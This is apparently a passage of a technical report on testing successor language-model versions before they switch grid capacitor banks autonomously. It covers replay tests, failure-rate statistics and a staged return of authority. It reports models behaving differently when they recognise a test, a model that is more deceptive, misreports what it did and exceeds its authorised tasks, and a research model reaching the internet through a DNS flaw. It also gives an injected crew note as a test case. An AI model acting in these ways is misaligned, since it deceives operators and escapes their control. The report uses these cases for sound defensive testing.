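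Even with 50 runs of a scenario, a utility could easily miss a fivefold rise in errors. If the old version is right 98% of the time and the new one 90%, the utility can expect one failure from the old version and five from the new, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. The few scenarios in which a mistake would be most harmful are therefore worth several hundred runs each.

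### Tests on power-system tasks

Researchers have begun to build tests for language models in power engineering. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a grid case, simulation tools, limits on what it may change, and a budget for checking its own results. The model has to find dangerous equipment outages and propose remedies. A hidden evaluator then checks by recalculation whether the proposals are physically valid, so a persuasive report does not help.

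The tested agents differed in their ability to find the worst outage. Some also wasted their budget on duplicate checks, and not all of them formally submitted an answer and backed it with evidence. A utility that scored only the final proposal would miss these problems.

Other new tests cover related tasks. *PowerBench* (2026) covers finding and reasoning over power-system information, *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) uses executable engineering tasks, and *How Do Tool-Augmented LLM Agents Perform on Real-World Energy Analytics Tasks?* (2026) covers energy analytics. Public tests like these could help a utility choose which successor models to study, but they cannot replace its own tests because they do not include its substations, prompt or tools.

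### A test sequence for the capacitor-switching model

The sequence below starts with the tests that take the least effort, so that the utility can reject a poor version early. The pass marks are suggestions. The utility should set its own before anyone sees the results, because a failure is easy to excuse when the old version is about to be retired.

| Stage | Material | Pass mark | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
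| Interface check | Every tool call, request setting and error message | The software reads every valid call and alerts an operator after every error | Software engineer |
| Replay | 1,000 past switching decisions | Score no lower than the old version's, and no negative flip that breaks a voltage limit | Operations engineer and a senior operator |
| Simulator | 200 simulated days in which the proposals take effect | No voltage outside 131.1 to 144.9 kV because of a proposal, and no repeated switching | Planning engineer |
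| Rare and hostile inputs | Double outages, missing readings, misleading notes | No unsafe proposal, and a request for help when essential data are missing | Protection engineer and security specialist |
| Repeated runs | 50 runs of every replay scenario, several hundred of the most dangerous | No reliable regression in a dangerous scenario | Analyst outside the project |
| Shadow operation | Three months of live inputs | An engineer has explained every disagreement with the old version | Control-room operators |

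The interface check is necessary because software can hide a retired model's errors. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, found silent failures in 14 of 180 genuine migrations. The software caught the error from the retired model and replaced it with something that looked harmless, such as an empty result. One program that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Capacitor software that turned an error into "no switching needed" would be just as misleading, and nobody would notice on a night when little switching was expected.

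For the replay, the utility gives both versions the voltages, outage lists and crew notes that were current when an operator made each past decision. The operator's decision was not always right, and a case may have several acceptable answers. Two engineers should therefore list the acceptable proposals for each case independently, without seeing either version's output.

Engineers cannot read 100,000 answers. A program can check a bank's name and the resulting voltage, but it is less reliable at judging a written explanation. Casey, Roberts and colleagues faced this problem with a commercial question-answering system that handles 5.3 million interactions a month (*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, 2026). They had people judge a limited sample and used those judgments to calibrate the automated scores and their uncertainty estimates.

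A replay tests each decision separately. If the new version connects a bank at 5:00 pm and the operator waited until 5:30, the record cannot show what the voltage would have been at 5:15 with the bank connected. A simulator can carry out the proposal and calculate that voltage. It can also reveal whether a model switches the same bank in and out all afternoon. Choi and colleagues propose pairing generative AI with a digital twin, a computer copy of the grid, which could serve as the simulator if the utility keeps it up to date.

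The two versions need a separate comparison on hostile inputs, because a new model can lose resistance to manipulated inputs that the old one withstood. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) calls these losses robustness negative flips and distinguishes them from ordinary negative flips. One test might add a sentence to a crew note claiming that the voltage limits are suspended for the day. In another, an operator might ask the model to agree with an unsafe plan. The utility should include every attack that the old version resisted.

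If the new version fails, engineers may be able to fix the prompt. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a routine in which a team runs its tests, edits the prompts for the failed tasks and repeats until everything passes, then runs a separate set of regression tests. At the software company Tursio, the first migration took a couple of months, and the routine cut that to a couple of weeks. Because engineers may fit the prompt to the tests, the utility should keep several hundred scenarios back and use them only once, on the final prompt.

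In shadow operation, the new version runs on live inputs and the software records its proposals without acting on them, while the old version continues to advise the operators. This stage can reveal problems such as slow answers at busy hours. The AI Wire's *Microsoft Foundry details six-phase process for migrating LLM models* (2026), a summary of Microsoft's advice, gives the example of a fictional retailer whose staged rollout exposed delays that earlier tests had missed. The example illustrates the risk but does not show how common it is. Three months of shadow operation covers only one season, so a version that does well in spring may not be tested under real stress until August.

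The people who wrote the prompt should not decide whether it passes. Remedial action schemes go to an outside reviewer for much the same reason. An engineer should read every confirmed negative flip and record whether it is acceptable, which might take a day for 25 cases. The operators also need the list of flips, since it shows where their experience with the old version no longer applies.

### How many trials are enough

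A test with no failures still leaves room for a small failure rate. If a version fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the utility needs enough trials that a version with that rate would pass them all only 5% of the time:

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

About 3,000 trials without a failure are therefore enough. A handy approximation is 3 divided by the rate. In the capacitor example the model makes a proposal every five minutes, or 105,120 a year, which gives the rates a practical meaning:

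| Failure rate the utility wants to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Wrong proposals a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1,051 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 105 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 11 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 1 |

A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 could mean two wrong proposals a week if the model makes 2,000 proposals a week. One failure during the test raises the number of trials required from about 3,000 to about 4,740. Even a good version may need these extra trials, because one that fails only once in 10,000 trials still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000.

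If the utility's own program for rejecting unsafe voltages stops 99% of the model's mistakes, it reduces an error rate of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. This holds only if the program and the model fail independently. Both use the same outage list, so a power line missing from the list could cause both to fail at once.

Correlated scenarios weaken the claim for a similar reason. An engineer might take 100 recorded days and make 30 variations of each by changing the load slightly. That gives 3,000 scenarios, but if the model misreads one day's outage list, it may fail all 30 variations of that day. If all 30 variations of each day pass or fail together, the test has only 100 independent trials, and a perfect score rules out only failure rates above about 3%.

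Real scenarios usually lie between those extremes. A common correction divides the number of scenarios by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of each group and r is the correlation within it. With groups of 30 and a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 scenarios count as about 770 independent ones, and a test without failures supports a failure rate below roughly 1 in 256. With a correlation of 0.5, they count as about 194, and the limit rises to about 1 in 65. A test without failures gives no information about r, so the utility has to estimate it from earlier versions or assume a cautious value.

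Repeated runs can't replace different scenarios. Running 60 scenarios 50 times each produces 3,000 trials, but they mostly show how the model behaves in those 60 scenarios. Toloka therefore counted its five runs of each workflow as one measurement. It also grouped the 711 workflows into 86 families of similar workflows and recalculated its results by resampling whole families. The regressions remained, so they were not caused by treating similar workflows as independent.

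The same caution applies to shadow operation. Three months of live inputs produce about 26,000 proposals, but the grid at 2:05 pm is much the same as it was at 2:00. If each day contains ten distinct situations, the utility has about 900 independent trials, enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 300.

### Where sampling falls short of a relay study

A relay follows a known curve, so a technician can test it at a few currents and infer much about how it responds to the currents in between. A language model has no such curve, so if it gives the right proposal at 140 kV and at 142 kV, it will probably be right at 141 kV too, but nobody can confirm this by calculation. An extra sentence in a crew note might also change the proposal.

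Relay studies also have gaps, as the firmware flaw at Dederang showed. An engineer can still investigate such a flaw by working through the relay's logic, and the relay will repeat the mistake under the same conditions. For a model, the utility can only estimate how often mistakes occur in situations like those the utility has sampled.

A relay also cannot distinguish a technician's test current from a fault, whereas some language models can tell a test from ordinary use and may behave differently as a result. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it reported that the model sometimes wrote during safety tests that it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to this recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that year that the models they tested took fewer covert actions when they recognised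 a test.

Those experiments tested for deception and similar misconduct, so they are not direct evidence about capacitor switching. But a model might still treat a tidy, invented scenario more carefully than a routine request at 3:00 am. The utility can reduce this risk by building its tests from recorded requests, including their abbreviations and missing readings. It can also compare the error rate in the replay with the rate in shadow operation, where the inputs are real. Even in shadow operation, the model could infer that nobody is acting on its proposals if it proposes connecting a bank and the next readings show the bank still disconnected. The old version receives the same readings whenever an operator refuses a proposal, so the software can report the new version's proposal as refused.

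Anthropic's experiment used interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity. This method can expose behaviour that ordinary tests miss, but it requires the model's weights, which customers of a hosted model cannot access. It also has not produced anything like a relay curve that would let an engineer calculate a model's answer to every input.

Sheng and Lu used internal information more modestly, to predict which correct answers an update would make wrong, known as negative flips. They tested small open-weight models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. The new version's confidence was the best predictor for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while measures of how much the two versions' probabilities differed helped more often with harder mathematics and code. The old version's uncertainty alone did not account for the flips, and combining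 several signals rarely improved the predictions.

A utility that hosts both versions could use such signals to send doubtful cases to an operator or back to the old version. If a vendor hosts the model, the utility can still test how changing an input affects the proposals. An engineer takes a scenario in which a major line is out of service, makes a copy with that line removed from the outage list, and sends each request 50 times. If the voltage calculation calls for different proposals but the model gives the same ones, it is not using the list, even if its average score is good.

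## Deciding whether the old version's authority carries over

Suppose the utility has let the old version switch the capacitor banks by itself for a year, and the version has made no dangerous mistakes. The vendor then announces that it will retire that version. The successor has passed the replay, the simulator runs and the other tests, and the utility must decide whether to let it switch the banks by itself from its first day in service.

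One view is that the permission belonged to the exact version and ends with it. Another is that the permission was based on the vendor's way of building models, so the vendor's next model inherits it. A third is that the utility granted permission for a task within set limits, and any version that passes the tests for that task may hold it.

### Exact version, vendor's process or tested task

The argument for limiting authority to the exact version is that a clean record describes only the system that produced it, and new weights make a new system. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics and software, past use counts as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical, according to Salako, Strigini and Zhao's *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (2021). *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous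 Systems* (2021) takes a similar view of machine learning, on the grounds that nobody can explain the models well enough to carry data over from earlier versions. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without external safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Such an order would also require separate approval for each model.

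Salako and colleagues find the IEC rule too strict. They argue that a small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does, so the old record is only slightly less relevant after one. This objection is persuasive when a utility moves the same model version to another cloud company, but weaker when the vendor replaces all the weights, because that is not a small change.

One argument for trusting the vendor's process is that good methods tend to produce good systems, and a vendor's earlier models show how good its methods are. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes a formal version of this argument that researchers have proposed for the nuclear industry. It treats the failure rates of several similar systems as draws from one distribution, estimates that distribution from their records, and applies it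 to the next system. Showing that the systems are similar enough is hard for software, and probably harder for AI models whose training the customer knows little about.

Western aviation regulators also rely on process. They want catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours, which no feasible test could demonstrate. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, explain that for software the regulators instead accept proof that the developer followed high-quality practices. This precedent is of limited help to AI vendors because an aviation developer has to supply that proof for each product, while a utility that calls a model through an alias trusts the vendor's process without seeing any proof.

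Even a good process can leave a large risk. Strigini (2025) gives hypothetical figures in which 90% of newly certified airliner models crash at most once in 10 million flights, while the other 10% crash once in 100 flights. A passenger who knows nothing else about a new model faces about a 1 in 1,000 risk of a crash on each flight, nearly all of it from the bad 10%. A utility would face much the same problem with a vendor that produces nine good versions out of ten.

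The advantage of the third view is that it concerns correct switching, which is what the utility needs. Regulators in other fields accept comparable arguments. Littlewood and colleagues mention the FDA's 510(k) procedure, which admits a new medical device that is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and French railway law, which requires that a change leave the system at least as safe as before. But a test written for the old version may miss the new one's mistakes, and the limits must also hold for a more capable model.

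The UK's nuclear regulator asks for two kinds of evidence. The developer must show that it built the system well, and independent checks, including statistical tests, must support the result. A utility could require the same evidence for a vendor's model, though the utility would usually have to provide the independent checks itself.

### Type approvals, operator certificates and new employees

In type approval, a laboratory tests samples of a relay design for accuracy and for resistance to heat, vibration and electrical interference before the design goes on sale. A utility can then buy hundreds of the relays without repeating the tests on each one, because they all share that design. A second copy of an AI model version is like another relay of the same design, but a new version is more like a new design, so it would need its own type approval.

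Regulators sometimes extend an existing approval to a modified design, and can misjudge how much the modification matters. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of how wrong a thorough approval can be. US regulators had approved it as a derivative of the 737, which they first certified in 1967. Two crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after new flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down.

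NERC requires the people who run the bulk grid in real time to hold a certificate, which they earn by passing an exam and keep through continuing education. The certificate is personal, so an operator's replacement needs their own, however good the predecessor was. The employer also trains the new operator on its own network before leaving them in charge.

An examination works for people partly because examiners know how people tend to fail. Someone who can explain how a line outage affects voltage will almost certainly notice when the outage list names that line. A language model might give a better explanation and still overlook the line, so passing is weaker evidence of what it will do at work.

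A new version is best compared to an employee who replaces a colleague. The job keeps its authority, but the newcomer receives it gradually, while someone else checks the work. A predecessor's good record may justify a shorter probation because it is evidence that the procedures and training are sound, but it does not show that the newcomer is careful.

### What the old record guarantees

In the capacitor example, the old version has handled 3,000 independent situations without a dangerous proposal, the number that the earlier test calculation required. The utility starts with a uniform prior, meaning that beforehand it considered every failure rate between 0 and 100% equally likely. Its confidence that the old version's rate is below 1 in 1,000 is then

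1 − 0.999^3001 = 95%

Suppose the utility is also 90% sure that the successor is no worse, whatever the old version's true failure rate. There is then about an 86% chance (0.95 × 0.9) that the old version's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 and the successor's is no higher, which would put the successor's below 1 in 1,000 too. If every later version inherits the permission without new tests, the utility has to multiply by 0.9 again each time.

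| Successions without new tests | Guaranteed confidence if the judgments are independent | Guaranteed confidence without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 86% | 85% |
| 2 | 77% | 75% |
| 3 | 69% | 65% |
| 4 | 62% | 55% |
| 5 | 56% | 45% |

The last column adds up the doubts. A 5% doubt about the old version and a 10% doubt about the successor leave at least 85% confidence, a bound that Littlewood and colleagues derive. If each version lasts 427 days, five successions take just under six years. By then, the original record would guarantee only slightly more than 50% confidence.

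These are minimum figures. If the failure rate rises from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 2,000, the successor is worse than the old version but still meets the target. The utility can't assume it will meet the target without testing it.

### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

Littlewood and colleagues study a new system that replaces an old one and does the same job in the same environment, such as software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. They assume that failures on different demands are independent and that the test demands represent real use. The assessor only has to supply statements they can defend, not a complete prior distribution. For example, they might be 99% sure that the old system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The researchers then calculate the worst result that any prior consistent with those statements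 could give. They call this method conservative Bayesian inference.

With those two statements and no tests of the new system, the worst-case average failure rate is 11%, because the statements allow an 11% chance that the new system fails every time. Ten tests without a failure reduce the rate to about 0.5%, and 1,000 reduce it to 0.104%. A short trial is therefore very good at ruling out a disastrous successor. After 10,000 such tests the rate is still 0.1%, because the assessor never claimed that the old system's failure rate was below 1 in 1,000.

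The paper also warns that adding the old version's record to the successor's is not cautious, even when an engineer is certain that the successor is no worse. If the successor passes 3,000 trials of its own, the combined record of 6,000 leaves a 0.25% chance that its failure rate is above 1 in 1,000. The conservative method leaves a 0.49% chance, because it allows for the possibility that a bad successor fails only slightly more often than 1 in 1,000, which would make it hard to detect.

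### How many new trials the old record can save

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, calculate what a very long clean record is worth. They assume "unconditional improvement", which means that the assessor is equally confident that the new system is no worse whatever the old one's true failure rate. As the old record grows without limit, confidence in the new system approaches

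φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ)

where φ is the confidence that the new system is no worse, ε is a failure rate that the old system is known to meet, p is the rate that the new one must meet, and n is the number of clean trials of the new system. With no new trials, the result is simply φ. If the utility is 90% sure that the successor is no worse, even a million clean proposals from the old version cannot raise its confidence in the successor above 90%. With ε at 1 in 10,000 and p at 1 in 1,000, it needs about 830 new trials to reach 95%.

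The capacitor utility's record is much shorter, at 3,000 trials. The table is based on that record and the same assumption and worst-case reasoning. It shows how many clean trials the successor needs for 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and how long those trials take if each day brings ten distinct situations.

| Confidence that the successor is no worse | New clean trials | Days |
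|---|---|---|
| 95% | 950 | 95 |
| 90% | 1,530 | 153 |
| 80% | 2,290 | 229 |
| 50% | 3,780 | 378 |
| Old record ignored | 3,000 | 300 |

At 90%, the old record halves the trial. Below about 67%, the utility may as well ignore the old record, because the worst-case method then requires more trials than a fresh start with a uniform prior.

A utility would struggle to justify 90%. Salako and colleagues suggest basing the figure on how often similar changes have made things worse, but a utility sees only about one model succession a year. If it again starts from a uniform prior, it needs eight successions in a row with no decline before it can be 90% sure that the ninth won't bring one, which would take more than nine years. Published comparisons are also discouraging. Two of the six average scores that Xu and Wu tracked across two OpenAI upgrades fell.

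The utility's own replay test is better evidence, since it compares both versions on the same switching decisions. If the successor makes fewer dangerous proposals, the utility can reasonably be more confident that the successor is no worse than the old version. The utility should not count the same scenarios again among the new trials.

### When a long clean record counts against the successor

Unconditional improvement is a strong assumption. Salako and colleagues give examples of changes that could justify it, such as fixing a known defect or adding an independent safety monitor. The monitor can stop some of the old system's failures and should cause very few of its own, so the combined system should be no worse than the old one, however good that was. Building a replacement from scratch with better methods does not justify the assumption, because although better methods produce better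 systems on average, an unusually good old system may still be better than a typical new one.

A new model version resembles the replacement built from scratch. Suppose a vendor's versions typically make a dangerous proposal once in 2,000 situations, but the utility's current version makes one only once in 50,000. The utility was lucky with that version, and the next one will probably make dangerous proposals more often.

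Salako and colleagues found this effect in their calculations. As the old system's clean record grows, the new system needs fewer trials at first, then more and more past a certain point. In one of their examples, which Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues re-examine, confidence in the new system peaks after about 500 million clean demands on the old one and then falls. No capacitor model will ever have such a long record, but the utility should still look at the old record before deciding how sure it is about the successor. A 90% figure that seemed fair for an average version may be too high for the successor to an excellent one.

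Some of the record can lose its value even if the version stays the same. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider what a self-driving vehicle's safe driving in winter shows about its safety in summer. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no worse, because difficult conditions make up 9% of summer scenarios and 14% of winter ones. In their example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. They object to the usual choice between keeping all the old evidence and discarding it, but leave software updates to future work. For the capacitor model, summer may well be the difficult season, so a clean winter would be even weaker evidence about summer.

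### Successors that are worse at staying within limits

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

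GPT-6.1 Astra had also improved by showing less "model laziness", the tendency to slacken when a task becomes difficult, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. In the capacitor example, a lazy model might leave a bank disconnected because the outage list is long. A persistent one might work through the whole list, find that the banks it is allowed to switch are not enough, and try to connect one it has no permission to use. A test that scored only the final voltage would score the persistent model higher.

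Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues point out that a change meant to improve performance need not improve safety. A vendor that calls a new model better usually means that it does better on the tasks in the vendor's tests, so a utility can't count that claim in the calculation as evidence that the successor is no worse at switching. According to Mint, the UK AI Security Institute also found that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, exceeded its authority in simulations more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

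OpenAI found the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra before release, which is evidence for trusting its process. But its tests missed the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in 2025. OpenAI also set the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, and a model that just meets that standard could still be worse than the version a utility already uses. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI will keep the base model and train it further, so a later release may share much of what GPT-6.1 Astra learned.

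Another incident bears on the idea that any version may hold the authority if the limits are right. On September 20, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to have no internet access reached a public chatbot through a flaw in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. Mint reports that monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. The capacitor model, at one proposal every five minutes, would make 30 proposals in two and a half hours.

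A tool that can operate only nine named banks limits the model more firmly than a network filter does, but the utility should still recheck the tool's permissions for each new version of the model. An older version may have stayed within those permissions only because it never found a gap in them.

### How AI developers reassess their own models

OpenAI does not treat the approval of one model as approval of the next, since it tested GPT-6.1 Astra afresh and compared it with its predecessor. However, developers do save effort when a new model is only slightly more capable. Anthropic's October 2024 scaling policy called for a full risk assessment once a model was notably more capable than the last fully assessed model. It defined "notably more capable" as a fourfold gain in effective computing power, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework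 of April 2025 covered every new frontier model, but smaller updates only if they brought an unexpectedly large gain in capability.

Under Anthropic's rule, small gains add up toward the trigger, as small changes do under NERC's 15% trigger. But both companies' triggers measured capability. A model can become worse at asking for permission without becoming more capable, and a capability trigger would miss that change.

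These assessments mainly concern severe harms, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, so a utility can learn little from them about voltage control, but they can still affect what a model should be allowed to do. On September 3, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with suitable tools the model could find new vulnerabilities and attack secure systems without a person's help. A utility that used such a model might want tighter limits than it set for the previous version, even if the new version was better at switching capacitor banks.

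### Returning authority in steps

As a compromise, the utility can let the permission expire with the old version but give the successor a shorter trial because of the old version's record. The successor at first only provides advice, then gains authority one step at a time.

Bishop and colleagues calculated in 2022 how fast such an expansion can go. The simplest version of their model assumes that demands are independent, conditions do not change, and no mishap has occurred so far. The assessor estimates the probability that the system has no dangerous fault, then chooses how confident they want to be that no mishap will occur. From these, the model gives a "confidence horizon", the amount of further operation that the clean record justifies. For 95% confidence, an assessor who was initially 92% sure that the system had no dangerous fault may continue for five times as long as it has already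 run, while one who was only 82% sure may continue for the same length of time as it has already run.

The horizon is measured in total operation, so a growing fleet reaches it sooner. If vehicles enter service at a constant rate, one clean year supports about 1.45 more years instead of five. A sudden increase in production shortens that period further.

Suppose the capacitor utility is 80% sure that its system has no dangerous fault and accepts 90% confidence. A clean record then justifies three times as much further operation. The successor can switch the banks at one substation for a month, at three the next month and at nine the month after. If it has no failures, it will then have 13 clean substation-months, which justify 39 more, or 4.3 months at nine substations. Bishop and colleagues use the same numbers for a small fleet of test vehicles.

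The 80% is the weak point, since nobody could credibly claim that a language model is free of faults. Bishop and colleagues accept a very low failure rate as an approximation to being fault-free over a short period. The 52 substation-months in this example contain about 15,600 distinct situations, so keeping the chance of a mishap to 1% requires a failure rate of about 1 in 1.5 million. A trial of a few thousand situations cannot show that the model alone meets that rate. The utility would have to rely on its voltage check and independent relays to stop a wrong proposal from causing an overvoltage, so the 80% has to describe the whole deployed configuration.

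The steps could look like this, with conditions that the utility fixes before the trial begins:

| Step | What the successor may do | Condition for the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | Make proposals that only go into a log | 900 distinct situations (about three months) with no dangerous proposal |
| Adviser | Make proposals that an operator approves or refuses | 1,530 distinct situations in total with no dangerous proposal |
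| One substation | Switch its banks alone when all lines are in service | 30 days with no overvoltage and no attempt to exceed its permissions |
| Three substations | The same | The same |
| Nine substations | The same | Renewal every four months, until the version retires |

If the successor makes a dangerous proposal, it becomes an adviser again and the count restarts. If it tries to use a bank outside its permissions, it should return to shadow operation even if the voltage stayed within limits, because GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were of this kind. Proposals still need operator approval in conditions that the trial has not covered, such as summer heat after a winter trial.

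The old version's record makes a large difference to how long the successor can work with full authority. With 90% confidence that the successor is no worse, the shadow and adviser steps take 153 days and the next two take 60, so the successor reaches nine substations after 213 days. If it is on sale for 427 days and the utility starts at once, about seven months of full authority remain. At 80% confidence, about four and a half months remain. If the utility ignores the old record, the same steps take 360 days and leave about two months, which may not be worth the effort.

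The adviser step also needs people. After a year in which the old version switched the banks alone, operators may be out of practice, and the utility may have given them other work. The utility should keep enough trained staff to review a proposal every five minutes, and should include some deliberately wrong proposals to check that the staff still read them.

Capacitor switching can wait for an operator, so returning authority slowly mainly takes up staff time. A fault must be cleared before an operator could respond, which rules out an adviser step. For such a task, the utility would have to go straight from shadow operation to full authority at a single site, or leave the task to a relay.

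## What to do when a model is retired before its successor is studied

A utility can return authority in steps only if the successor goes on sale early enough to be studied before the old model is retired. A network busier than the one in the earlier examples might require 20 distinct switching decisions a day instead of ten. Studying 3,000 of them in shadow operation, enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, would take 150 days.

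### A calendar for replacing Claude Opus 4.5

Suppose the utility uses Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic will retire on January 22, 2027. A 150-day study had to begin by August 25, 2026 to finish in time, but Anthropic announced the retirement on November 23, 90 days after that deadline.

The table lists the possible successors in the same family, taking each release date to be a year before the earliest retirement date.

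| Successor | Released | Days until January 22, 2027 | Earliest retirement | Days of use before then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Feb 5, 2026 | 351 | Feb 5, 2027 | 14 |
| Opus 4.7 | Apr 16, 2026 | 281 | Apr 16, 2027 | 84 |
| Opus 4.8 | May 28, 2026 | 239 | May 28, 2027 | 126 |
| Opus 5 | Jul 24, 2026 | 182 | Jul 24, 2027 | 183 |
| Opus 5.5 | Sep 22, 2026 | 122 | Sep 22, 2027 | 215, from Feb 19 |

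Opus 5.5, the recommended replacement, was released 28 days too late, because a study begun on its release day would not end until February 19. Opus 4.6 leaves plenty of time for study but might be retired two weeks after the utility adopts it. Opus 5 fits best because a study begun on its release day would end on December 21, leaving a month to fix problems.

To replace Opus 5 by July 24, 2027, the utility must start another study by February 24, about a month after the switch. Anthropic calls its retirement dates tentative, so the utility may have more time, but it can't plan on that.

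Six months' notice is barely enough time to study a successor model before the old one is retired. OpenAI announced on October 1, 2026 that it would shut down GPT-5.1 on April 1, 2027, 182 days later. A 150-day study would leave the utility 32 days to choose a successor and adapt its software. In Microsoft's US government cloud, the old and new models may overlap for only 30 days. The utility could collect 600 decisions in that time, enough to rule out failure rates above 1 in 200.

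### Studying every release or buying time

The utility could start shadow operation for every successor on the day it is released. Anthropic released five Opus models between February and September 2026, so three studies would have been running at once for much of the year. The main burden is on the engineers' time, but they can postpone most of the work by recording each version's proposals from the start and reading them only if the utility wants to adopt that version.

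Having several candidates also makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. If three candidates each fail on average once in 1,000 decisions, the chance that at least one gets through 3,000 without a failure is 14%, compared with 5% for a single version. The utility should choose its candidate before anyone looks at the results, or require a longer record.

Another option is to keep the old version running. OpenAI offers some customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but they have to ask its sales team, and OpenAI publishes no price. If a server with eight processors cost $24 an hour, a 28-day overrun would cost about $16,000 and a full year about $210,000. The utility needs a signed agreement before the shutdown, because OpenAI does not promise this to everyone.

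Amazon Bedrock, a service for renting models, sets its own retirement dates. A model first enters a "Legacy" stage, and active customers can sometimes pay for extended access near the end of it. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a blog post, gives the extended-access price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as $6 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $30 per million output tokens. A proposal with a 10,000-token request and a 1,000-token answer would cost 9 cents. One proposal every five minutes would cost about $26 a day, far less than an engineer's salary.

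Bedrock is not a reliable way to keep using a retired model either. According to the same post, some models launched since September 7, 2026 spend only 45 days in the Legacy stage. AWS's *Model lifecycle* says that customers can't buy new reserved capacity for a Legacy model, and that requests fail after its end-of-life date unless the customer has a private arrangement with the provider. Moving the same version to Bedrock would also require a retest.

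### Running an open-weight model

A utility that stores a model's weights on its own machines can keep using them for as long as it likes, and can hash the file to confirm that nobody has changed it, as it would with relay firmware. *Testing Fine Tuned Large Language Models for Power System Analysis* (2026) describes a planning system that runs offline, partly because cloud services put critical infrastructure data at risk. A vendor's product may also be able to run locally, and *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners in six other countries, advises operators to ask the vendor whether it can.

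The hardware is expensive. A model with 300 billion weights, stored at one byte each, fills 300 GB of memory, so it needs at least four 80 GB processors. The utility also needs a second server in case the first fails, and staff who can patch the serving software without altering the model's answers. If they introduce a fault like the ones at Anthropic in 2025, there are no users outside the utility whose complaints might reveal it.

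Open-weight models are also weaker overall. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 in late September 2026. Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of other leading open models.

That gap of about 12 points matters less for capacitor switching than for open-ended research or programming, because the model has to read a short outage list, run a power-flow calculation and name a bank. If an open model and a closed one each complete the same 3,000 decisions without a failure, the utility has equally good evidence for both. The stronger model may still do better on rare cases, such as an ambiguous crew note during a double outage.

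A narrow task can still be too hard. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) used the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 to run studies for connecting new equipment to the grid. The model chose the right tools in 84% of 50 scenarios and passed 49 of 56 tests of whether it could correct its own mistakes. Those rates would be too low to let a model switch grid equipment without approval. DeepSeek-V3 is now old, so newer open models might do much better, but the utility would have to test them.

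### Freezing a model or updating it

A frozen model builds up a longer test record. At 20 decisions a day, three years without a failure add 21,900 trials, enough to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 7,300. A utility that replaces its model every 427 days gets at most about 8,500 trials from each version, even counting the days it spends studying the model.

The frozen model also keeps its flaws. Suppose engineers discover that whenever two power lines are out of service, the model overlooks the second. They can make the checking program send every double outage to an operator, but they can't correct the weights directly, the way a manufacturer corrects firmware. Retraining might fix the flaw but would require a new study.

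Freezing a model also helps attackers, because anyone can download the same open weights, privately try thousands of misleading crew notes, and then use one that works. The grid keeps changing, so a frozen model can become outdated, as the relay settings at Sir Adam Beck did.

CISA recommends regularly updating and validating AI models. That makes sense for a load forecaster, but each new set of weights for a general-purpose model would start another 150-day study.

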